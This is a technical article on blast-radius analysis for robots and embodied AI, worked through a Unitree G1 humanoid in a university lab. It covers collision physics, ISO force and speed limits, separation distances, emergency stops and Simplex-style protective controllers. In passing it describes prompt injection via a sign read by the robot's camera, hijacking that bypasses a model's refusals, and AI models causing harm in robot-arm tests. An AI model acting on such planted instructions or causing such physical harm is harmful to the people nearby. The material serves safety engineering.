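# Blast-radius analysis for robots and other physically capable AI systems

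## What blast radius means for a machine that can move

Blast-radius analysis means working out, before a machine goes into use, everything it could touch, move, transmit or damage if one of its parts failed or someone else took control of it. The idea in this form comes from data centres, but it matters more for robots, vehicles, drones and AI agents with an arm because they have actuators, the motors, grippers, pumps, heaters and other parts that turn commands into physical effects. People can usually undo a software mistake, but *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a robot's mistakes are often irreversible and can hurt people, break objects or damage the robot itself.

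### From explosives to cloud computing

A bomb's blast radius is the distance within which its explosion has an effect. Cloud engineers borrowed the phrase for the damage that one failed or breached component can do to everything that depends on it. *Blast Radius* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) gives an example from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its backup power supplies had grown so large that they needed a dedicated room of lead-acid batteries, and trouble in that room could affect a great many machines. AWS designed a smaller supply and put one in every rack. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares such designs to a ship's bulkheads, the walls that keep water from a hull breach inside one compartment.

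Chaos engineers, who deliberately break parts of a running system to learn how the rest responds, apply the idea of blast radius to their own tests. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* makes them responsible for containing the harm from an experiment. The O'Reilly book chapter on that responsibility, *Minimize Blast Radius*, opens with the Chernobyl disaster, which began as a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps.

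Two points in the cloud literature apply directly to robots. Kang (2025), in slides for AWS, defines blast radius as the "maximum impact" of a system failure, so the term refers to the worst outcome, not the typical one. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, treats blast radius as having both extent and duration. Engineers can therefore reduce it by containing a failure or by recovering from it quickly.

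The term has since been used to score the risk of AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) makes blast radius one of twelve dimensions of risk. An agent scores low if its failure would affect a single user, medium if it could affect a department, and high if it could affect a whole enterprise or the public. This scale suits a company's databases but fits robots badly, because it measures how far a failure spreads and not how badly it hurts each person. A robot that crushes one person's hand would score low. The framework would still place that robot in its top tier, because irreversible effects score high on another dimension and one high score is enough.

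Robot safety standards are not much help with a definition this broad. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of physical AI, write that existing standards treat safety mechanically and cover only immediate harm on impact. Their examples of what this misses are a robot that hands a knife to a toddler and an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound. A robot that streams a private conversation to a stranger also does harm without hitting anyone.

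### The example machine

For example, a small humanoid robot might share a university laboratory with students and use the laboratory's wireless network. The laboratory's door opens onto a corridor. The robot has the body of a Unitree G1 EDU, the version of the G1 for buyers who want to write their own programs. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells the G1 from $13,500.

Unitree says the robot weighs about 35 kg with its battery, stands 1.32 m tall and has between 23 and 43 joints. The arm can hold at most about 3 kg (2 kg on the basic model), and much less in some postures. The robot has a depth camera, a 3D lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), four microphones, a speaker, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It receives software updates over the air. A charge lasts about two hours.

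The product page lists no speed. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) gives 2 m/s, a slow jog, but in Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree* the company describes the trotting speed as "greater than 2m/s", so 2 m/s is not the maximum. Unitree also asks users to keep a "sufficient safe distance" from the robot but doesn't specify how far that is. The example machine walks untethered. When MIT bought a G1 EDU in 2025, the robot came with a gantry to hang it from but no straps to attach it.

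### One command, part by part

Suppose a student asks the robot to fetch a cup from the far bench. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the path from words to physical effect as a chain, given here without its time steps:

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

The system uses its task, memory and sensor readings to estimate its surroundings. From this estimate it derives its internal reasoning, a plan and an executable action. The action changes the robot's own state and then the state of the room, which the sensors read again. In some systems a single AI model handles everything from the readings to the action, and the steps between are hidden. A fault can enter at any step, and an early fault tends to grow. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) traces a misclassified object through flawed reasoning and an unsafe plan to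 a dangerous action.

The **sensors** don't move anything themselves, but if the camera or lidar fails, the later steps work from false data, and the robot may walk into a student it didn't detect. How much harm the loss of one component can cause depends on the robot's body. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (2024) considers a wheeled robot that has to pick up and deliver a cube. If an attack disables its arm, it can't deliver the cube, but it is no more likely to hit something as it drives around. A humanoid needs a gyroscope to keep its balance, and a false reading can make its 35 kg body fall on whatever is next to it.

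The **AI model** interprets the request and picks the actions. If it errs, it can send any command that the interface below it accepts, so the choice of interface limits what an error can do. A student team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a two-level interface for its own G1. The high level takes walking velocities and arm commands. The low level, which a programmer has to enable when building the software, sets each joint motor directly. A model with access to only the high level can still walk the robot into someone, but it cannot control a knee motor individually.

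The **main computer** consists of two computers. According to Unitree's developer documentation, one runs the company's motion control program and is closed to customers, while the other is for customers' programs. In the laboratory, the AI model runs on the open one. A fault or an intruder there can send any command the motion computer accepts, while one on the motion computer can send any command the motors accept. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of a G1, which found a central board in the chest that also distributes power and connects to the motor drivers. One failure on that board could affect many joints at once.

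The **motor controllers** turn a target into electric current. A failed controller in one knee can apply the wrong torque, up to 120 N·m on the EDU, or none at all. Either failure can topple the robot. That is roughly the most a single controller can do, but the fall could injure a person or damage items on a nearby bench.

A **safety controller**, in robots that have one, is a separate part that enforces a stop, a speed limit or a force limit without depending on the part that plans the actions. It can fail by stopping the robot for no reason, which may make a two-legged robot fall, or by not stopping it when it should, which lets any other fault continue for longer. Unitree's specifications for the G1 don't list a safety controller. The robot may still have one, but the laboratory has no documented part to rely on. The Carnegie Mellon interface has an emergency mode, but it is part of the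 same software that passes on the commands, so an intruder in that software could disable it.

The **radios** carry commands in and data out. If the Wi-Fi drops, a stop command from a student's laptop may never arrive. An outsider who gets in through the Wi-Fi has access to a computer inside the university's network that also has cameras and can walk.

The **cloud service** is furthest from the cup and may have the longest reach. Mayoral-Vilches recorded persistent connections from the G1 to external servers, carrying audio, video, spatial and actuator data without the user's explicit consent. The programs that held these connections open included the one that reports the robot's state and one that manages updates. Whoever controls an update service can change the software on every machine that accepts its updates, in this laboratory and in others.

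### Malfunctioning, misled, hijacked

The same collision in the corridor can have very different causes, and the cause determines which defences still work. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides physical harm into purposeful and accidental. That division is more useful to a court than to an engineer, because it counts both a broken motor and a misunderstood instruction as accidental. Distinguishing three starting cases is more useful here.

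A malfunctioning machine misbehaves because of a fault, without an attacker or a harmful instruction. Such faults are routine. The Carnegie Mellon team repaired more than ten of the robot's three-fingered hands in one autumn. A malfunction can affect any part, including the protective ones, but nobody is directing the machine to find a way out.

A misled machine is one whose AI model chooses a harmful action while its other software is intact. The cause may be an ordinary error. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because its model doesn't predict that the glass will slide. Someone may also have planted an instruction, for instance on a sign that the camera reads. Liu, Guo and colleagues stress that an attacker then doesn't need to break into a motor controller, because changing the information the model trusts can be enough. *When Coding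 Agents Get Arms* (2026) examines a general coding agent that drives a robot and has web access and a command line. Such an agent can combine individually harmless calls into a harmful outcome. A misled machine still stays within any speed limit that its motion software enforces.

An attacker who hijacks a machine can run commands directly, regardless of the AI model's output, and can remove any limit that exists only in software they control. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't stop this attacker, who can bypass the model. The only remaining limits are those the attacker can't reach, such as the strength of the motors, a separate stop circuit or a locked door.

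### A working definition

All of this fits into one definition. For a component c and a stop at time T, let

B(c, T) = the set of states of people, objects and connected systems that c can bring about before the stop.

The bound on harm is the worst harm in that set:

H(c, T) = the maximum of h(x) over all x in B(c, T),

where h(x) measures how bad the state x is, including what follows from it after the stop. The measure has to look past T because stopping the robot does not recall a flask in mid-fall or a file that has already left the building. Control engineers use the name reachable set for all the states that a machine can bring about from where it is within a given time. B(c, T) is the reachable set with c failed or in hostile hands, extended to the people and networks around the machine.

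For software agents, Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a definition of the same kind. Let p be one link in a chain of delegation that runs from a user through an agent to its sub-agents. Its maximal blast radius is

BR(p) = R(p) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p) }.

R(p) is the set of resources that p has permission to use, and blast(r) is the number between 0 and 1 that the system's operators assign to resource r in advance. The bracket keeps only resources whose number is no greater than the remaining damage budget. Muruaga proves that this set never grows as authority passes down the chain, because each link receives at most the permissions of the link above, the budget ceiling cannot increase, and the amount already spent cannot decrease. A compromised sub-agent can therefore do no more damage than its position in the chain allows.

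A robot has no such guarantee. Authority shrinks along Muruaga's chain because software outside the agents enforces the permissions at every link. In a robot, a command passes through a series of checks on its way from the AI model to the motors, so a component further along has fewer checks left between it and the motors. The motion computer receives commands from the program that fetches the cup, but a failure in the motion computer can cause movements that the program could never have requested. An analyst therefore has to work out B for each component separately, and cannot assume that the component issuing commands sets the limit for those that carry them out.

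The other difference is that B keeps growing until the robot is stopped. If the example machine starts 5 m from an open laboratory door and moves at 2 m/s, stopping it after two seconds keeps it in the room, because it has covered at most 4 m. After ten seconds it could be 15 m down the corridor, and everyone there belongs to B. If nobody stops it, it can keep moving until its battery runs out, and in two hours at that speed it could in theory cover more than 14 km. The network part of B grows much faster, because a hijacked robot can send a camera image or attack a neighbouring computer well before anyone reaches the stop button. A quick stop therefore limits where the robot can walk much better than it limits what the robot can transmit. Alt and colleagues add that shutting down robots already in use may mean visiting them one by one in warehouses, hospitals and homes, which can make T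 very long.

Risk differs from blast radius because it also weighs likelihood. In its simplest form, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes a set of tests called RoboRisk that gives evidence about risk. Six leading AI models controlling a robot arm caused harm in between 9% and 77% of its tasks. Those figures are a reason to prefer one model over another, but they do not limit how bad the harm could be, which depends on the arm, what it is holding and who is within reach. A software patch that makes hijacking half as likely lowers the risk but leaves H(c, T) unchanged. Shutting the laboratory door, if the robot cannot open it, removes the corridor from B even if the robot fails as often as before.

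Engineers disagree about how to keep B small. Some would limit it through the robot's body and surroundings, with low mass, limited force and energy, and walls. Others rely on protective functions that neither the AI model nor an intruder can change, and others on checking each action before the robot carries it out. People who share one of these views may still disagree on four other questions. The first is whether an inventory, the list of a machine's sensors, actuators, computers, radios and ports with who can reach each one, can ever be complete. The second is whether a compromise stays in one machine or spreads through the fleet, meaning all the machines that share a maker's cloud service, credentials or updates. The third is whether the people responsible should plan for the worst case, as methods that start from consequences do, or for the likely one. The fourth is whether restrictions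 on a robot's use should depend on what it can do or on who made it.

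## Limiting the body and the space around it

An attacker who takes over every computer in a light robot with weak motors cannot make it heavier or stronger. This is the main reason for limiting harm through the body and its surroundings. Limits on mass, motor strength and arm length, along with walls, work equally well against a malfunctioning, misled or hijacked machine, so the analyst doesn't have to predict which one the laboratory will face. The limits are also easy to check. A technician can weigh the example machine, measure its arms and test the lock on the door in an afternoon, and software updates will not change the results. Continuous learning does not change arm length or motor strength either, although Perlo and colleagues warn that it strains existing methods of safety testing, as does high autonomy.

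A wall that the robot cannot open, climb or break also makes a quick stop less important, because the physical part of B(c, T) cannot grow past it. This limit holds even if the student responsible for the stop button presses it late or is out of the building.

This argument covers only physical limits. A published top speed may just be a software setting, and an attacker who has compromised the motion computer can run the motors at full power. The calculations below use the example machine's published speed of 2 m/s, which the machine can exceed, so the results are not upper limits.

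### How far the robot can reach

A fixed arm reaches as far as its own length plus whatever it is holding. A walking robot adds the distance it covers before it stops:

reach = arm length + travel speed × time to stop

The time to stop includes noticing the problem, sending the command and braking. If the robot moves at 2 m/s, takes two seconds to stop and has a 0.5 m arm (an assumed figure), it can reach 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5 m from its starting point, half a metre short of a door 5 m away. But the robot is 1.32 m tall, and if it topples forward after stopping, its head can land 5.3 m from the starting point, on the corridor side of the doorway. For a machine that can fall, the formula should use arm length or body height, whichever is larger.

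*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes a more exact method. For each point in a planned movement, the software calculates the volume the robot could sweep through after a stop begins, including the tool and any part attached to it. The volume depends on the robot's reaction time and brakes. This method suits a factory arm with a known path, but a hijacked humanoid has no path the analyst can rely on, so the safe assumption is a full circle around it.

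Objects can also leave the hand. A cup released 1 m above the floor takes about 0.45 seconds to land. If the hand is moving horizontally at 5 m/s, again an assumed figure, the cup lands more than 2 m beyond the point of release.

### Energy in a walk, a fall and a grip

A moving body's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared. For the example machine, with a mass of 35 kg and a speed of 2 m/s, this is ½ × 35 × 2² = 70 J. Speed matters more than mass because doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

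A fall releases more. If the robot topples like a rigid pole with its weight spread evenly, its centre of mass drops by half its height, and the energy released is

E = m × g × L/2 = 35 × 9.81 × 0.66 ≈ 227 J

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. That is more than three times the energy of the walk. The top of such a pole reaches the floor at √(3gL), or about 6.2 m/s. A robot that bends its knees and puts out its arms will land more gently, but an attacker has no reason to let it. Cutting the power doesn't remove this energy either, and may be what causes the fall.

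A heavier machine can be less dangerous than a lighter one when it walks but more dangerous when it falls. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, lists the humanoid Figure 01 at 60 kg, 5 ft 6 in (1.68 m) and 1.2 m/s. Its kinetic energy at that speed is 43 J, but the same pole calculation gives about 490 J if it falls.

The clamping force at a joint is the motor's torque divided by the distance from the joint:

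F = τ / r

The example machine's knee joint has a maximum torque of 120 N·m, which gives a force of 400 N at 30 cm from the knee, near the ankle. At 10 cm the force is 1,200 N, so a hand caught behind the knee as the leg folds is in far more danger than one near the foot. The arms are weaker. Holding their rated load of 3 kg takes about 29 N, although a motor can often briefly push harder than its rated load implies.

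### The ISO contact model

To judge whether these numbers are acceptable, an analyst needs to know what a person can tolerate. The most widely used limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO moved most of this specification into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. That edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, because the robot alone does not determine whether the work is safe. The force limits are now in Annex M, which is formally guidance, but the main text refers to it and requires measurements of contact force.

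ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the struck part of the body can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp that part against something else, such as a wall.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit step by step. They treat the robot as one mass, m_R, the struck part of the person as another, m_H, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v and the spring compresses until both masses move together. Conservation of momentum gives that shared speed as v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is the energy stored in the tissue:

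E = ½μv², with μ = (1/m_R + 1/m_H)⁻¹

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k, so if F is the highest permissible force, the permissible speed is

v_max = F / √(μk)

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066 (2023)* lists a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit is for quasi-static contact, and ISO allows twice as much in a brief impact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces (2022)* therefore uses a limit of 280 N for the first half second after impact and 140 N after that. The stiffness has to be entered in the formula as 25,000 N/m.

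If the example machine walks into a student's chest and its full 35 kg counts as moving mass, the reduced mass is 35 × 40 / 75 = 18.7 kg. The permissible energy is 280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.57 J, and the permissible speed is 0.41 m/s. At 2 m/s the impact transfers 37 J, about 24 times the limit, and the formula predicts a peak force of nearly 1,400 N.

ISO's own rule for the robot's mass gives a milder result. It counts half the moving mass plus the payload, or 17.5 kg for an example robot with no payload. By Zanella and colleagues' analysis, the case is harsher for a student standing against a wall, because the chest cannot move away. The tissue may then have to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, and the lower force limit applies.

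| Chest contact | Robot mass counted | Permissible energy | Permissible speed | Energy transferred at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student can recoil, ISO mass rule | 17.5 kg | 1.57 J | 0.51 m/s | 24 J |
| Student can recoil, whole robot | 35 kg | 1.57 J | 0.41 m/s | 37 J |
| Student against a wall, whole robot | 35 kg | 0.39 J | 0.15 m/s | 70 J |

The choice of mass therefore matters less than whether the student can step back. A wall keeps the robot out of the corridor, but the robot can also pin a person against it. Even a motionless robot can exceed the clamping limit if it is lying on someone, since its full weight exerts 343 N.

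Small changes to the body will not make 2 m/s acceptable, because at that speed the formula would permit a robot of only about 0.8 kg. Padding could in principle make that speed acceptable, but it would have to compress by about a quarter of a metre to absorb 37 J without exceeding 280 N. Thinner padding helps at low speeds. In one test position in the study of soft skins, the formula permitted 0.16 m/s for an industrial arm, and 0.32 m/s when the skin's softness was included. Padding that relies on softness alone, with no sensor inside, also keeps working when the software is hostile.

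These limits are based on pain rather than injury. Zanella and colleagues trace them largely to a University of Mainz study that pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the pressure until it became painful. The limits had first appeared in recommendations that, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, grew out of a project by the German social accident insurers' research institute. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) later tested more than 100 people with a pressure gauge and also with a pendulum, which allowed it to measure responses to real impacts. An impact at 24 times the energy limit would almost certainly hurt, but the model doesn't predict whether it would break a rib. Injury limits exist, but Zanella and colleagues note that they come mainly from cadavers, crash dummies and accident reconstructions, which are poor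 guides to mild injury in living people.

Zanella and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need to assume a fully inelastic collision, one in which the two bodies don't bounce apart, because the force peaks before any bounce begins. This weakens a common criticism of the model. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint (2023)* describes the specification as making that assumption, while real collisions fall somewhere between fully inelastic and a perfect bounce.

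### Why the model fits a walking robot badly

ISO did not write these rules for the example humanoid. ISO (2016) states that ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful elsewhere. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition excludes domestic uses, service robots that deal with the public, and robots mounted on mobile platforms. A laboratory can use the numbers for comparison, but meeting them would not make the humanoid compliant with these rules.

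ISO's rule of counting half the moving mass makes sense for an arm bolted to the floor, because the parts near the base hardly move when the hand hits someone. When a humanoid walks, its whole body moves forward, so counting all 35 kg is more cautious. The true figure depends on posture and on which part strikes. An outstretched hand on a flexible arm has much less mass behind it than a stiff torso. Zanella and colleagues say that, even for fixed arms, the rule's estimate can be too high or too low depending on the arm's position.

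The tissue-compression model also leaves out what happens after the moment of greatest compression. At that moment the student and the robot are moving together at 0.93 m/s, and about 33 J of the original 70 J remains as kinetic energy. The student may then stumble backwards and hit a bench, or the robot may lose its balance and fall on the student.

The robot could also hit someone in the face instead of the chest, because its head is roughly level with the face of a seated student. For brief impacts, ISO doubles the force limit everywhere on the body except the face and skull. For a Franka Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average permissible speed of 1.55 m/s against the chest and 0.22 m/s against the face.

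### Keeping people at a distance

If contact at a useful speed is too dangerous, the alternative is to stop the robot before it touches anyone. ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part and any person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the equation from ISO/TS 15066:

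S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are the distance the person covers, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, its braking distance, a margin for how far the person can reach in before the sensors respond, and the uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot. In the 2025 edition this calculation is in a binding annex, unlike the force limits. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses a simpler form, written here with one reaction time and one uncertainty term:

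S = (v_r + v_h) × t_react + (v_r/2 + v_h) × t_stop + C + Z

The robot's speed counts only half during braking because it slows steadily to zero. Suppose the robot walks at 2 m/s towards a student who is approaching at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react and the robot takes one second to stop. Allow 0.8 m for the student's outstretched arm and 0.1 m for uncertainty. Apart from the robot's speed, these are assumed values. The distance is then

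S = 3.6 × 0.2 + 2.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.2 m

Many laboratories don't have 4.2 m of clear floor. The student's walking accounts for 1.9 m of that, which the robot's designers can reduce only by making the robot stop faster. Slowing the robot to 0.4 m/s with the same braking cuts the total distance to about 1.7 m.

The required distance is very sensitive to the reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that designers have to use the worst-case time, including the effects of hardware faults. If an AI person-detector usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 0.7, they have to use 0.7, which adds 1.8 m to the required distance.

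Two terms in the equation need changing for a humanoid. The lidar study puts the uncertainty in an arm's position at about 0.1 mm and treats it as negligible, but a robot that works out its own position as it walks cannot count on that precision. The equation also assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, whereas a humanoid that stops abruptly may topple. Adding the robot's height to allow for a fall brings the distance to 5.5 m.

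Monitored separation depends on working sensors and on a stop that an attacker cannot block, so it isn't purely a limit on the body or the room. If a robot is hijacked, only a barrier or keeping people out while the robot is on can guarantee the distance between the robot and people.

### The Figure AI allegations

Allegations about a larger machine suggest that walking speed can be a poor guide to how hard a humanoid can hit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

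Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel says he ran impact tests in July 2025 where the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain." He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that the tests were on the Figure 02 model, and that Gruendel alleges the company removed a safety feature because the chief engineer disliked how it looked.

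Figure AI denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court."

The news reports don't give the force in newtons or name the part of the body whose pain threshold Gruendel used, so outsiders cannot check his comparison with a skull fracture. A force of that size is plausible, though. By the ISO formula, the example machine would produce almost ten times the 140 N limit by walking into someone's chest at 2 m/s, and a fist can move much faster than the robot walks. The walking speed in a brochure is therefore not enough for the analysis, which also needs the speed and effective mass of the hand, measured with the motors at full power.

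### Knives, hot drinks and hotplates

The main objection to relying on a weak body is that many harms need almost no force. In the RoboRisk tests, introduced in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Other tasks involve moving a cleaver around a person's arm or handing someone a pan that has been heating. Zhu and colleagues point out that limits on force, speed and separation cover only hazards that an engineer can specify in advance. A robot can follow a collision-free path and still put an electrical device in water.

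The contact model allows a robot much less speed with a blade than with a blunt tool, because pain depends largely on pressure. As the contact area shrinks, so does the permissible force, and with it the permissible speed. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO's force limits assume contact over at most 1 cm². If a sharp tip touches 1 mm², a hundredth of that area, the example machine's permissible speed against a chest drops from 0.41 m/s to 4 mm/s. Applying a rule for blunt contact to a knife gives only a rough estimate, but no plausible correction would make the robot both useful and safe with a blade pointing at someone.

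When hot liquid spills, most of the harmful energy comes from the liquid rather than the robot. If the cup on the far bench holds 0.3 litres of coffee at 90 °C, the coffee gives off about 63,000 J as it cools to 40 °C. Only part of that heat would reach a student's skin, but the robot's impact at full walking speed transfers just 37 J. A hotplate is worse, because turning the knob takes a fraction of a joule and the mains then supplies perhaps a kilowatt until someone notices.

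Supporters of physical limits can reply that the analysis should also cover the robot's tools, payload and surroundings. The laboratory can keep blades in a locked cupboard, put lids on hot drinks, move glassware more than 1.3 m from the robot's route so that the robot cannot fall on it, and fit the hotplate with a key switch. It can also give the robot a gripper that is too wide to hold a knife, or a mechanical clutch that slips above a set force. These measures do not require the AI model to recognise a hazard, and they still work after a hijacking.

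This reply is sound, but it makes the bound less permanent because the contents of a bench, unlike the robot's mass, change whenever a student puts something down. A scalpel left out overnight is enough to invalidate the analysis. The laboratory then depends on people following rules, which is a weaker guarantee than a low mass or a solid wall. A payload limit doesn't help much either, because a robot limited to 3 kg can still lift a large bottle of solvent.

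The other drawback of these limits is that the robot can do less work. Hartmann and colleagues describe a new category, Class I, in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot makers. A Class I robot has a moving arm of no more than 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 0.25 m/s. Its arm has at most 0.31 J of kinetic energy, below the 0.39 J limit for a chest against a wall, and ISO accepts less reliable safety controls on it than on stronger robots. Drone regulators similarly grade the risk to people on the ground partly by size and speed. But a Class I robot is too weak to lift a heavy box, and the example machine far exceeds the category's mass and speed limits.

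Slowing down a stronger robot also reduces how much work it can do. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm could move at an average of 1.55 m/s if it could only touch a person's chest and the person could recoil. If it might pin someone's face, it could move at only 0.10 m/s. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that for faster work, keeping people and robots apart will often be more practical than limiting force.

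How much this matters depends on the job. At 0.41 m/s, the example machine takes 24 seconds instead of five to cross a 10 m laboratory. Nobody would mind that when it is fetching a cup, but the same reduction in speed could make a warehouse robot uneconomic. A cooking robot needs knives and heat, so its owners cannot keep them out of its reach, and someone has to limit what it does with them. Physical limits also do almost nothing to restrict what a robot can transmit.

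## Protective functions that the AI and the attacker cannot change

A protective function makes a stronger robot acceptable, because it can restrict the robot when a student comes near and leave it at full strength the rest of the time. By contrast, a robot that is too weak to hurt anyone is just as weak when the room is empty. The protective function doesn't depend on the part that plans the robot's actions, so it should still work when the plan is wrong.

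The best argument for this approach is that such a part has very little to do. To fetch a cup, the example machine's AI model has to interpret a sentence, recognise the cup and find a route around the students. Nobody can test every combination of words, objects and people in advance. A speed monitor only compares a measured speed with a stored limit. An engineer can read its whole program, test it across the robot's range of speeds and work out what happens when each component fails. The monitor works the same way whether the robot is carrying a cup or a box, and the laboratory can replace the AI model every week without testing the monitor again.

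A separate limit also catches errors that better reasoning would not prevent. Ma, Guo and colleagues argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) that an action can match the user's intention and still cause a collision or a fall, because reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing. They add that the same action can be safe in one posture and dangerous in another, so a single check before a movement is not enough. A speed monitor measures the robot's speed throughout the movement.

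A protective function mainly shortens T, the time until the stop, in the blast radius B(c, T). If a monitor detects a fault in 0.2 seconds and the example machine then brakes from 2 m/s in one second, the machine travels 1.4 m. A student who has to notice the problem and find a button will usually take longer than the monitor.

### Stops, monitors and limiters

The simplest protective function is the emergency stop, a button that overrides whatever the machine is doing. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the actuators immediately, Category 1 brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power, and Category 2 brakes it and leaves the power on. A well-designed emergency stop button works by breaking a circuit, so a broken wire also stops the machine. Not every robot has an emergency stop.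 Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that the humanoid industry didn't even have the "easy big red button."

A watchdog timer is a counter that the main program has to reset at short intervals, say every 100 milliseconds. If the program crashes and misses a reset, the timer triggers a stop. The example machine would travel 20 cm in that time at 2 m/s. A watchdog doesn't detect bad commands, because the program on a misled machine keeps resetting the timer as usual, and an intruder can reset it too.

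Speed and zone monitoring does respond to what the robot is doing. The monitor reads the robot's speed from two independent sensors and stops the robot if they disagree or if either reading is too high. A laser scanner scans the floor around the robot and triggers a slowdown or a stop when something enters a set zone. With the reaction time, braking and walking speed assumed earlier for the separation distance, the example robot could walk at its full speed of 2 m/s until a student came within about 4.6 m. The scanner would then have to slow it to 0.4 m/s, and stop it if the student came within 1.7 m.

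A circuit that limits a motor's current also limits its torque, because torque is roughly proportional to current. Reducing the example machine's maximum knee torque from 120 to 30 N·m would cut the clamping force 10 cm from the joint from 1,200 N to 300 N. But the robot also needs knee torque to stand. If it balances on one leg with the knee 10 cm in front of the line of its weight, the knee has to supply about 343 N × 0.1 m = 34 N·m. A limit low enough to protect a trapped hand could therefore make the robot collapse.

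Current limits suit the arms better, but they don't cap speed, so the arms also need a speed limit. A steady push of 29 N, the force needed to hold an arm's rated load, would accelerate a hand with an assumed effective mass of 2 kg to 3.8 m/s over half a metre.

Engineers call such a function safety-rated when they can show that it rarely fails dangerously. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), Agility's humanoid, Digit, has a safety controller that meets performance level d. ISO 13849-1, which defines these levels, requires level d functions to have a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

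Field experience can hardly confirm a figure that low. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours in total. Even if all those hours counted, a controller with ten times the rate of dangerous failures that the level allows would have about an even chance of running that long without one. The evidence has to come from the design and from component tests. The rating also doesn't account for attacks, which don't happen at random.

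### Handing control to a simpler program

Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is more flexible than a monitor that can only cut the power. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, runs the machine in normal use. A simple controller can do much less, perhaps only bring the machine to a halt, but engineers have verified that it does this reliably. A third program, the decision module, checks many times a second whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after one more command from the complex one. If it couldn't, the decision module switches to the simple controller before that command runs.

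Aviation engineers call the same idea run-time assurance. US Air Force F-16s have such a system to prevent crashes into the ground, and it needs no information about the pilot's intentions. When the aircraft is about to run out of room to pull up, the system rolls it upright, puts it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot.

This design is useful for AI because the safety proof covers only the simple controller, the decision module, and the sensors and actuators they use, so it holds for any complex controller, however bad its commands. The design loses some performance because the decision module has to assume the worst about the next command and will sometimes interrupt a movement that would have ended safely.

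Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a similar arrangement in the Digit robot, where an onboard safety computer can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. This was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

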